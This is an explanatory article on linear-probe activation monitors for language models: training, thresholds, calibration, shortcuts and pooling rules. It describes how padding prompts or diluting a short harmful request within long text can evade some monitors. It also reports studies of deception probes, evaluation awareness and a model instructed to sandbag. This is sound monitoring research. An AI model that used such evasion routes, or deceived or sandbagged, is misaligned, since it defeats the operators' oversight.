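# Linear probes on pooled activations as monitors of language models: pooling, thresholds and the comparison with sparse autoencoders

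## What an activation monitor reads and what it decides

An activation monitor is a classifier that checks a language model's traffic by reading the numbers the model computes internally instead of the text. It scores each prompt or answer and raises an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. The operator can then block the request, stop the answer or send the case to a slower and better check. Operators want such monitors because determined users can get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) starts from this weakness and describes monitors built at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyber attacks. The simplest activation monitor is a linear probe, whose score is a weighted sum of the internal numbers plus a constant.

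### From a prompt to a matrix of numbers

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, of fixed length. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, each embedding has 4,096 entries.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, and a feed-forward part, which works on every token's vector separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running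 total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

After layer 16, halfway through a 32-layer language model, each token has one vector, called its activation. For example, a 200-token prompt might give a matrix of 200 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 819,000 numbers. A monitor at layer 16 reads only this matrix.

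In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so each row depends only on the text up to that point. In the prompt "How do I kill a Python process", the row for "kill" would be the same if the prompt continued with "my neighbour" instead. The row for "process" can include information from "kill" and "Python", so it can reflect the harmless meaning of the whole question. A reading from a single token may therefore be misleading or very informative, depending on the token's position in the text.

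Individual columns mean little on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the entire residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. The architecture therefore doesn't reserve any column for a particular concept. A classifier has to combine all the columns, and a weighted sum is the simplest way to do that.

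### What the alarm is about

An activation monitor can flag the prompt, the answer, or something the model has not done yet. The choice of target determines which labels the training data needs and what counts as a success.

A prompt is complete before the monitor runs. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious real-world harm, such as when a member of the public wants medical or investment advice. Kramár and colleagues look for cyber-offensive prompts and leave the model's answers to future work. In both cases a careful reader could in principle label the prompt, although McKenzie and colleagues concede that "high-stakes" is fuzzy and that people disagree about it.

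A monitor of the answer reads the activations of tokens the model has produced. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) summarises an early example, a 2023 experiment by Azaria and Mitchell. They collected activations from a middle layer while a model processed output text, labelled the statements true or false by hand, and trained a small neural network to tell the two apart.

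Ashok and May trained linear probes on the activation of the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, to predict what it would eventually do, such as decline to answer. The probes could abstain when their confidence was low. They made a prediction for over 15% and 44% of the items in two sets of partly unanswerable questions, and for 83% of a set of malicious and benign requests. Those predictions matched the model's later behaviour more than 90% of the time. Long answers were harder to predict. The probes also failed to predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong, which Ashok and May attributed to the model lacking the knowledge needed to tell. That limit may not be general, since *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) fits probes on the last few tokens before the answer to predict a model's success rate, which is much the same target.

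Prediction from the prompt alone has limited accuracy, because a model that samples its words at random can do different things with the same prompt. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, drew ten responses to each prompt from four reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to more than one outcome. In one example from a refusal test, the chance that the response would end in compliance was 70% when it opened with "Okay, so I need to" and 40% when it opened with "Alright, so I need to".

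They then tested prediction during the reasoning. After each sentence, they had the model finish its response ten times, recorded how often the behaviour occurred, and trained a linear probe to predict that frequency from the activation at the end of the sentence. Across models and behaviours, the probe identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time. A second probe of the same design, trained only on activations from final answers, where the behaviour was already in the text, was clearly worse at forecasting, though the gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning. This is the best evidence that recognising a behaviour and predicting it are different tasks inside the model as well as by definition, since a probe that recognises a refusal in the text is poor at predicting whether one is coming.

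Timing matters for a monitor, but the literature often groups together probes that differ in it. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), for example, treats probes for whether a statement is factual and probes for whether a model will refuse as readings of the current run. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) defines timing relative to the onset, the token at which a failure begins. A monitor can classify the finished response, detect the failure after the onset, or warn before it. Only a warning leaves time to stop or steer the model before any of the failure appears.

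### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Write h₁ to h₄₀₉₆ for the entries of one token's activation. A linear probe computes

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

where training has fixed the weights w and the constant b, 4,097 numbers in all. The sum is the token's score. Many probes pass it through a function that squeezes it into the range 0 to 1, and the score before squeezing then goes by the name of logit. A pooling rule combines the readings of all the tokens into one score for the text, and the monitor raises an alarm if that score exceeds the threshold. The same probe with two different thresholds makes two different monitors, one stricter than the other.

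To see what a threshold does, suppose someone tests a probe on 100 prompts it should catch and 1,000 harmless ones.

| Threshold | Target prompts flagged (of 100) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 1,000) | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 100 | 75% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 95 | 400 | 95% | 40% |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of target prompts that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that do. Each row of the table is an operating point, the pair of rates at a given threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The rates can mislead because neither reflects how rare targets are. If one prompt in a thousand is a target, even the strictest threshold in the table would produce about 25 false alarms for every true one.

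The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a random target prompt scores above a random harmless one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is what random scores would give. If we join the table's three points with straight lines and include the endpoints where the monitor flags nothing (0, 0) and everything (1, 1), the AUROC is about 0.89.

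The probe with that high figure misses 60% of its targets at an FPR of 1%. Real probes can also have a high AUROC and miss many targets at a low FPR. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 on datasets quite unlike their training data, yet at an FPR of 1% their best probe caught only about 43% of the high-stakes cases. The best language-model classifier they tried caught about 55%. They conclude that neither would be adequate on its own where false alarms directly affect users. Researchers like AUROC because it lets them compare classifiers without agreeing on a threshold, but an operator has to run the monitor at one threshold, so an average over all thresholds is of little help.

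AUROC also may not reflect how early an alarm comes. De Negri and colleagues studied responses that fall into a repetitive loop and never get out of it. Such responses always run to the length limit, so a rule that checks whether the limit has been reached gets an almost perfect AUROC, even though it fires only on the last token, too late to give any warning. On one model, Apertus-8B-Instruct, the AUROC of their probes stayed above 0.96 whichever layer the probes read, but the share of the 256 tokens before the loop that they flagged was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. The AUROC did not reflect this difference because it was calculated from each response's highest token score, which usually occurred deep inside the loop.

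### Why a probe is cheap

The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that classifies the conversation. Kramár and colleagues note that this could double the cost of the service if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe avoids this expense because it uses activations that the monitored model already computes to answer.

A probe scores an activation of 4,096 entries with one dot product and an added constant, which takes 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions, or 8,192 operations. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it reads, so a separate classifier the size of Llama-3.1-8B needs about 16 billion per token, close to two million times as many. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens, the probe performs about 8 million operations, while the classifier performs about 16 trillion, plus roughly 2% more for the attention between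 tokens. Even a classifier with one billion parameters needs about 240,000 times as many operations as the probe. McKenzie and colleagues, who count in the same way, report computational savings of six orders of magnitude for probes on the larger Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 entries.

These figures cover only running the monitor, not labelling the data or training. They apply only if the operator has access to the deployed model's activations, which customers who use the model through a company's interface usually don't. Some probes also save less. De Negri and colleagues tried a version that adds small trainable parts to the layers beneath the probe. Because the model that writes the answer must stay unchanged, this version has to run the text a second time through the altered layers.

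### From instrument to alarm

Linear probes began as a way to study neural networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier, or probe, to each of many layers in image-recognition networks. They trained the probes separately so that probing never changed the network. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers.

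A layer cannot hold more information about the image than the layer before it, but Alain and Bengio explain that the network rearranges the information until a linear classifier can use it. They compare a photograph of a lion with its raw bytes, which contain at least as much information but would not help a person recognize the lion in time to react. Similarly, a low probe score on a language model may mean that the property is absent, or only that the chosen layer does not hold it in a form that a weighted sum can detect.

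Probes were first used as instruments for studying models and only later as monitors. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, argued for using simple probes to oversee deployed models. It reported that the probes' accuracy was competitive with that of strong text classifiers, and that the two methods' errors were uncorrelated. By early 2026, Google was running probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini model.

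A researcher may use a probe only to learn that information about cyber attacks is present at layer 16, but an operator who uses one as a monitor needs a single verdict per conversation. The operator must therefore decide how to pool thousands of token readings into one score, and where to set the threshold so that false alarms stay tolerable on traffic that nobody has labelled. A monitor can also be built from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It is an open question whether those features do better than a probe on the raw activations.

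## How a linear probe is trained and what its score means

Training a linear probe means choosing its weights and constant so that target texts get high scores and harmless texts get low ones. The language model stays fixed and runs once over each training text. Fitting the probe to the resulting activations is a small statistics problem.

### Fitting the weights

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect texts and label each one as target or harmless.
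2. Run the language model over every text.
3. Store one activation per text from a chosen layer, such as the last token's activation or the average over all tokens.
4. Fit the weights and the constant to the stored activations and their labels.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe this way to tell test questions from ordinary use. The training set contained 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 opening messages from real chats. Devbunova ran each one through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, stored the last token's activation, rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1, and fitted the weights by logistic regression.

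Logistic regression is the usual method. It chooses w and b to minimise

J = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₄₀₉₆²)

where n is the number of texts, sᵢ is the score of text i, and yᵢ is +1 for a target and −1 for a harmless text. A target with a score of 3 adds only 0.05 to the sum, while a target with a score of −3 adds 3.05, so the first term falls as scores move to the correct side of zero. The second term, called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily.

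The penalty matters because a probe often has more weights than training texts. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), for instance, fits probes to 400 examples with between 2,048 and 2,560 entries each. With so many weights, some setting of them will almost always classify every training text correctly, even if the labels are shuffled. Perfect accuracy on the training texts is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a real pattern, and the penalty determines which of the many perfect solutions training produces.

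The simpler alternative is the difference of means. Average the activations of the target texts to get μ₊, average those of the harmless texts to get μ₋, and set

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Training requires no optimisation. Setting the constant to b = −w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2 puts the boundary at the midpoint between the two projected means, as *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) does.

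### Where the two methods disagree

Suppose an activation has only two entries, and being a target moves a text 2 units to the right. Formality, which is equally common among targets and harmless texts, moves a text along the diagonal. Four texts might then look like this:

| Text | Activation | Difference-of-means score | Logistic score (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, formal | (3, 2) | 6 | 1.54 |
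| Target, informal | (−1, −2) | −2 | 0.92 |
| Harmless, formal | (1, 2) | 2 | −0.92 |
| Harmless, informal | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1.54 |

The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference-of-means probe has w = (2, 0) and b = 0. It puts two of the four texts on the wrong side of zero, because formality also moves a text to the right and a second weight of zero cannot correct for that. Logistic regression gives roughly w = (1.23, −1.08), again with b = 0. Its negative second weight subtracts the effect of formality, so all four texts land on the correct side.

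The gap depends on the penalty. With λ = 10, the logistic weights shrink to about (0.045, −0.004), which is almost the difference-of-means direction, and the fit makes the same two mistakes. When all the scores are close to zero, each text has nearly equal influence on the weights, and if the classes are the same size, their combined effect is in the direction of the difference between the means.

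*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses a picture like this one to argue against using logistic regression to find how a model represents a property. In the example, the property lies along (1, 0), but logistic regression returns a direction tilted well away from it. For classification, Marks and Tegmark propose a correction, w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around them. The correction tilts the boundary to allow for variation unrelated to the label. They prove that it gives the same direction as logistic regression when data is unlimited and both classes have equal covariance. With fewer texts than columns, Σ has no inverse, so one must first add a small constant to its diagonal.

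Leaving the covariance correction out of a difference-of-means probe hurts a detector more when the property is hard to read. Marks and Tegmark found that plain difference-of-means probes carried over to new datasets about as well as logistic ones on models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, but not on a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, the corrected probe beat the plain one by only 0.002 in AUROC on 54 easy cases, but by 0.117 on 22 hard ones, and logistic regression behaved much like the corrected probe. Logistic regression seems the safer default for a monitor, since the choice matters in the hard cases.

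### Data, layers and seeds

Real examples of what a probe should detect are often scarce, so researchers ask a language model to write them. The model may rely on stock words, as McKenzie and colleagues found when they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages. They then had GPT-4o invent situations first and write user messages for each in varied tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o also rated each message's stakes and its confidence in that rating from 1 to 10, and the team removed messages with middling stakes or low confidence. Finally, they fitted a classifier that only counts words, and removed messages whose label could be guessed from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

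The finished probe still classified a question about fetching a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and deleting the word "emergency" changed the classification. Adding as few as 32 labelled real samples from the datasets used for testing improved the probe, and the synthetic data still helped when there were 256 real samples.

GPT-4o also supplied the labels for the test data, so a good result could partly mean that the probe agrees with GPT-4o. McKenzie and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that human labels closely matched GPT-4o's, in some cases more closely than two human annotators matched each other. I think a bigger worry is that they discarded ambiguous items from the test sets too, so the reported accuracy applies only to clear cases, while live traffic also contains unclear ones.

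Contrastive pairs are another way to address the stock-word problem. Each pair consists of a target text and a harmless text that match in everything except the property, so averaging the differences cancels whatever the two share. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built deception pairs from 306 true facts. Both texts in a pair contain the same unfinished fact, preceded by an instruction telling the assistant to be honest in one and deceptive in the other. The probe uses only activations from the tokens of the fact, because the words "honest" and "deceptive" would make the task trivial. Difference-of-means probes can work with very few pairs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) computes its direction from 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic.

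Researchers usually choose the layer by cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they split the training texts into five parts, fit a probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Doing this at every layer shows which one works best without using the final test data. Both members of a contrastive pair must stay in the same part, or the probe gets tested on near-copies of its training texts. McKenzie and colleagues found that accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then slowly declined. Bajwa and Poesio, working with a 32-layer model, chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and 20 for high stakes. For deception, layer 12 had little advantage over nearby layers, since every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996.

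A probe can also use activations from several layers, joined end to end. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe has 8,192 weights if it uses two layers and 12,288 if it uses three. The number of labelled texts stays the same, so each added layer makes overfitting easier. All the probes described here use a single layer.

The random seed affects only some probes. Computing a difference of means involves no randomness, and the logistic loss above has a single minimum, so a solver run to convergence finds the same weights every time. McKenzie and colleagues instead used gradient descent with early stopping, so the starting weights and the order of the texts could affect the result. They trained each probe three times and reported the spread.

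### Why a score is not a probability

Logistic regression converts a score s to a value between 0 and 1 with p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Before reading a p of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the text is a target, one has to check that the probe is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the texts that get a p of about 0.9 are targets.

Training does not guarantee this on new texts. In the four-text example, the informal target gets p = 0.72 with λ = 0.1 and p = 0.93 with λ = 0.01, although both fits use the same data and rank the texts in the same order. With no penalty, the weights would grow without limit, because larger weights always lower the loss when a line separates the classes, and every p would approach 0 or 1.

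The mix of training texts also enters the score. *Fast high-dimensional mean testing via logistic regression* (2026) writes the model in a form that makes this visible:

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(π₊/π₋) + β₀ + β·h

π₊ and π₋ are the shares of target and harmless texts in the training set. The first term is zero when the shares are equal. If one text in a thousand in real traffic is a target, the term should be about −6.9. A probe trained with equal shares assigns p = 0.9 to a text that scores 2.2, but the text's chance of being a target in that traffic is below 1%, even if the probe is otherwise perfectly calibrated.

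Difference-of-means scores are even harder to interpret as probabilities, because their scale depends only on how far apart the two means are. A common solution is Platt scaling, which converts each score s to 1/(1 + exp(−(As + B))), with A and B fitted so that the results match the observed frequencies on labelled data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) applies it to a linear classifier that doesn't output probabilities. If A is positive, the scaling keeps the texts in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. The resulting probabilities are reliable only for traffic similar to the labelled data used to fit A and B.

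Even a calibrated score would describe the text, not what the language model "believes" about it. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not what he believes.

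### What else the probe may have learned

Training rewards a probe for predicting the label, regardless of which information in the activations it uses. If another property correlates with the label in the training texts, the probe may detect that property instead, and a test on similar texts won't reveal this.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes, which are not linear, on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Trained on statements about other subjects, the probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. When the researchers negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. After they added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose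 only to between 53% and 60%.

Accuracy below chance suggests that the probes had learned a feature whose relation to truth reverses in negated statements. One candidate, from Marks and Tegmark, is the probability that the language model assigns to the text. This probability correlates with truth at 0.85 for simple statements that place a city in a country, but at −0.63 for the negated statements, because "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the statement false. A probe that responds to closely associated words would do well on the plain statements and badly on the negated ones.

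They tested this idea with linear probes. Training the probes on statements together with their negations improved performance on other datasets, mostly on other negated statements. They also trained probes on text with no factual content, labelled only by whether its last word was likely. These probes could tell true statements from false ones where likely statements tend to be true, but did worse than chance where likely statements tend to be false, so likelihood alone can't explain the truth probes' success. *Truth is Universal* (2024) later reported a direction that separates true from false statements, whether or not they are negated. This direction lies in a two-dimensional space that also appears in several other model families. The failure on negated statements therefore seems to come more from the training data than from a limit of linear probes.

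Other correlates are harder to remove. Levinstein and Herrmann list "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online" among the properties that would fit their training labels almost perfectly. A researcher can only label statements whose truth is known, and such statements tend to be widely believed and easy to check.

A probe can also use format as a shortcut. Devbunova trained a probe to detect test questions, using benchmark questions, which follow rigid templates, and casual chat. The two groups were matched for length, so length could not explain the probe's results. When a language model rewrote ordinary user requests as benchmark items, the probe classed 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without the template, had almost no effect. The probe also missed all the test items written as conversation.

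Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. This probe had an error of 7.2% on the rewritten requests and recognised all the conversational test items. That is a large improvement, but the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise the sources.

The standard way to check whether a probe relies on shortcuts is to compare it with control baselines. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a difference-of-means probe for the same distinction on Llama-3.3-70B. It reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. They concluded that the probe wasn't merely relying on spurious correlations.

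The baselines support a weaker conclusion. They rule out length and special characters as the whole explanation, but not multiple-choice layout. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts classed as tests often had more structure, and that real users' maths questions could trigger the probe. They had also picked the best of 80 layers using the same dataset that gave the 0.816, which tends to inflate the score. Devbunova's experiment shows why test texts in which a shortcut doesn't predict the label give stronger evidence than a baseline for each suspected shortcut. It used another model and other prompts, so it doesn't show that Nguyen and colleagues' probe relied on format.

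### Detecting, steering and removing

A probe's direction w can do more than produce a score. Researchers also edit activations with it while the model runs, either to push the model towards a behaviour or to take the information away:

- **Detecting** computes the score and leaves the model alone.
- **Steering** replaces h with h + αw, where α sets the strength of the push.
- **Removing** replaces h with h − (u·h)u, where u is w scaled to length 1, so that nothing is left along that direction.

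The four texts from earlier show that the direction that separates two classes best is not always the one whose removal makes them indistinguishable. With a very weak penalty, logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which separates the classes perfectly. After that direction is removed, the position along the remaining diagonal, (1, 1), still ranks targets above harmless texts in three of the four possible pairs. The difference of means, (1, 0), is a worse detector, but removing it leaves both classes with the same two points, (0, 2) and (0, −2), so no classifier can tell them apart.

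In real models, an activation can also contain information that the model doesn't use. Marks and Tegmark tested for this by steering. They shifted activations along a probe's direction while the model judged whether a statement was true, and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. On LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on statements about cities, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77, although the two probes classified statements about equally well. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58.

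Conversely, the difference-of-means direction from the likely-word texts classified truth poorly but scored 0.70 in the same steering test on the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain why.

Bajwa and Poesio tested probes for both detection and steering on three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detected best on unfamiliar data and the difference of means steered best. For sycophancy the order reversed, but this may be due to their set-up, because they never steered with the probe that had detected it best. High stakes was easiest to detect at layer 20 and to steer at layers 6 to 10. On one set of deception scenarios, a logistic probe had an AUROC above 0.95, but steering along its direction made the model slightly less likely to call a transcript deceptive.

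Even successful steering may not change what a model does. On the unfamiliar deception and high-stakes data, steering shifted the model's yes-or-no verdicts about a transcript, but its freely written answers changed little, as graded by a second model. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar when they told Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along their probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt recovered 83%.

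Removing a direction from the activation tests whether a behaviour depends on that direction. Steering can't test this, because a hard enough push along a merely correlated direction may also change the output. In one example Devbunova describes, Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently under evaluation and found a direction whose removal suppressed the behaviour. A failed removal is harder to interpret, since later layers may rebuild the information from other parts of the activation.

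An operator who only wants to detect a property can use a direction that does not affect the model's behaviour, as long as it still correlates with that property in live traffic. Anyone who plans to suppress a behaviour by editing activations needs to test whether the edit actually suppresses it, because a high AUROC does not show that the edit will work.

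## From many token readings to one score

A linear probe scores each token separately, so a 1,000-token prompt produces 1,000 scores, which the pooling rule has to reduce to one. When a prompt contains a whole codebase and a two-sentence harmful request, the choice of rule can determine whether the request noticeably affects the final score.

From here on, hₜ is the whole activation of token t, and sₜ = w·hₜ + b is that token's raw score, before any mapping to the range 0 to 1. The text has n tokens and a pooled score S.

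### Reading one position

The simplest rule uses only the last token:

S = sₙ

A good argument for using the last token is that only it can attend to the whole text. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compared positions on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the last token did best on all of them. On the Llama model, its F1, a score out of 100 that falls with missed targets and false alarms, was 86.3, compared with 84.1 for the average over all tokens and 80.6 for the first token.

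Users can weaken the last-token rule because they decide how a prompt ends. The same experiment added harmless words to the end of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusal training. The rule's F1 fell from 86.3 to 85.0 with 50 extra tokens, and to 81.5 with 200.

A fixed suffix takes this choice away from the user. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, appended a question to each prompt asking whether it contained harmful biological information, and read the last token of that question. With m added tokens, the rule is

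S = w·hₙ₊ₘ + b

The probe then always reads the same token, and the question can prompt the model to gather the relevant information there. The drawback is that the monitored model has to process the added tokens. The team's illustrative estimate of the overhead is 3% of that model's compute, compared with 0.1% for a probe without a suffix.

### Averages and maxima

Mean pooling uses every token equally:

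S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n

For a linear probe, it makes no difference whether one averages the scores or the activations:

(1/n) Σₜ (w·hₜ + b) = w·((1/n) Σₜ hₜ) + b

Because a linear probe's score for the averaged activation equals the average of its token scores, an operator can store one averaged vector per training text, fit the probe to those vectors, and still compute a score for every token later. Bajwa and Poesio use such token scores to draw heatmaps of the text. The equality holds only for raw scores. Squeezing each score into the range 0 to 1 before averaging gives a different result, and so does passing each activation through a small neural network first.

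Maximum pooling takes the highest token score:

S = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

When pooling takes the maximum of each entry, the order of pooling and scoring matters even for a linear probe. Suppose two tokens have the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3). The pooled vector is then (3, 3). A probe with w = (1, 1) and b = 0 scores both tokens at 3 but the pooled vector at 6. With w = (1, −1) and the same b, the first token scores 3 and the pooled vector scores 0.

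The entry-by-entry version also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the residual stream and the probe's weights together leaves every token's score unchanged but changes the pooled score. This version can still work in practice. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) used it to detect environmental, social and governance content in text, and found it the best of three rules for the social and governance categories. Using the last token worked best for the environmental category, which was the easiest.

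### Dilution and stray spikes

For example, a probe with a threshold of 3 might score two texts of 1,000 tokens each. The first is an attack in which 20 consecutive tokens somewhere in the middle score +6 and the other 980 score −1. The second is harmless, but one token scores +8 and the other 999 score −1.

The attack's mean score is (20 × 6 − 980)/1,000 = −0.86, far below the threshold. At these scores, the harmful passage would have to fill 572 of the 1,000 tokens to raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold to −0.9 would separate the attack from the harmless text, which has a mean of −0.99. But harmless texts vary, and one with a mean of −0.8 would then raise a false alarm.

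The maximum has the opposite problem. It gives the attack a score of 6 and the harmless text 8, so any threshold that flags the attack also flags the harmless text.

Two rules in common use smooth the scores before taking the maximum. The exponential moving average (EMA) mixes each new score with the running value:

E₀ = 0,  Eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁,  S = maxₜ Eₜ

The maximum of rolling means averages each run of k consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

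Rₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋ₖ₊₁)/k,  S = maxₜ Rₜ

With α = 0.5, the EMA is about −1 before the stray token and jumps to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−1) = 3.5 at that token, which triggers a false alarm. A rolling mean over ten tokens never rises above (8 − 9)/10 = −0.1 on the harmless text, and it reaches 6 on the attack.

| Rule | Attack | Harmless text | Result at threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1 | −1 | Misses the attack |
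| Mean | −0.86 | −0.99 | Misses the attack |
| Maximum | 6 | 8 | False alarm |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 | False alarm |
| Rolling mean, k = 10 | 6 | −0.1 | Both right |

The rolling mean is robust here because a single token has little effect on it. One token alone would need a score above 39 to raise an alarm, while six consecutive tokens at +6 are enough. A harmful passage much shorter than the window would not raise an alarm.

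The EMA's mistake comes from its α and its use of raw scores. An EMA with α = 2/17 looks back about as far, on average, as a 16-token window. It gives the attack 5.4 and the harmless text 0.06. The original version from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues keeps α = 0.5 but first squeezes every score into the range 0 to 1, so one token can add at most 0.5. The same squeezing turns the threshold of 3 into 0.95. The harmless text reaches only 0.63, so it raises no alarm, while the attack is still caught on the fifth harmful token.

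Their results suggest that dilution is a real problem for the mean. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. They trained the EMA and mean probes identically, so only the pooling at test time differed. They then compared both with separate classifiers of several sizes at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the monitored model. The EMA probe performed between the classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much, and the suffix probe did about as well as the EMA probe.

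### Weights that depend on the text

A softmax-weighted average gives high-scoring tokens more influence without ignoring the rest:

S = Σₜ aₜsₜ / Σₜ aₜ,  where aₜ = exp(sₜ/τ)

With a very large temperature τ the rule gives the mean, and with a very small one it gives the maximum. On the two example texts, τ = 5 misses the attack with a score of −0.46, and τ = 1 raises a false alarm on the harmless text with a score of 7.0. At τ = 1.5 the attack scores 3.8 and the harmless text 1.6, so the rule classifies both correctly.

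That success depends on the length of the text. If the same 20-token passage sits in a text of 100,000 tokens, the softmax score at τ = 1.5 drops to −0.85. Each ordinary token has under 1% of the weight of a harmful one, but the 99,980 ordinary tokens together outweigh the 20 harmful ones. The rolling mean for the 20-token passage is still 6.

An attention probe learns the weights. It has one vector, q, that determines how much each token counts, and another, v, that determines the token's contribution:

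S = Σₜ exp(q·hₜ)(v·hₜ) / Σₜ exp(q·hₜ) + b

Setting v = w and q = w/τ gives softmax weighting again, apart from the constant. Training can also produce a q that points in a different direction from v, so that a token can get a large weight without having a high score. Some versions add up the results of several heads, each with its own q and v. Every head still divides by a sum over the whole text, so an attention probe can also suffer from dilution.

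Kramár and colleagues remove the division in an architecture they call MultiMax:

S = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ·yₜ) + b

The outer sum runs over the heads, and yₜ is the activation transformed by a small two-layer network. Each head uses the token where its own value is highest, so different heads can respond to different parts of the prompt, and ordinary tokens cannot dilute the result. However, adding text can raise a maximum but never lower it, so a long harmless prompt has many chances to produce a high score.

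Their rolling attention probe is a compromise. It computes the attention average separately inside every window of ten tokens and takes the highest window:

S = maxₜ [ Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ) ] + b,  with j running over the ten tokens that end at t

This formula is for one head, and the default probe has ten heads. Neither this probe nor the MultiMax probe is linear in the activations, because of the small network.

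### How much the rule matters in short texts

For texts of a few hundred tokens, the choice of pooling rule makes a modest difference. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 properties of text, such as academic tone and toxicity, in three open models. Most of the passages had 300 to 500 tokens. The best rule, which was based on windows, had a mean AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. Changing how the probe's direction was computed made a larger difference, about 0.15.

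The average combines properties of varying difficulty. Six were so easy that every rule scored above 0.90. On properties of medium difficulty, the best rule beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11. The last token was also less consistent across models.

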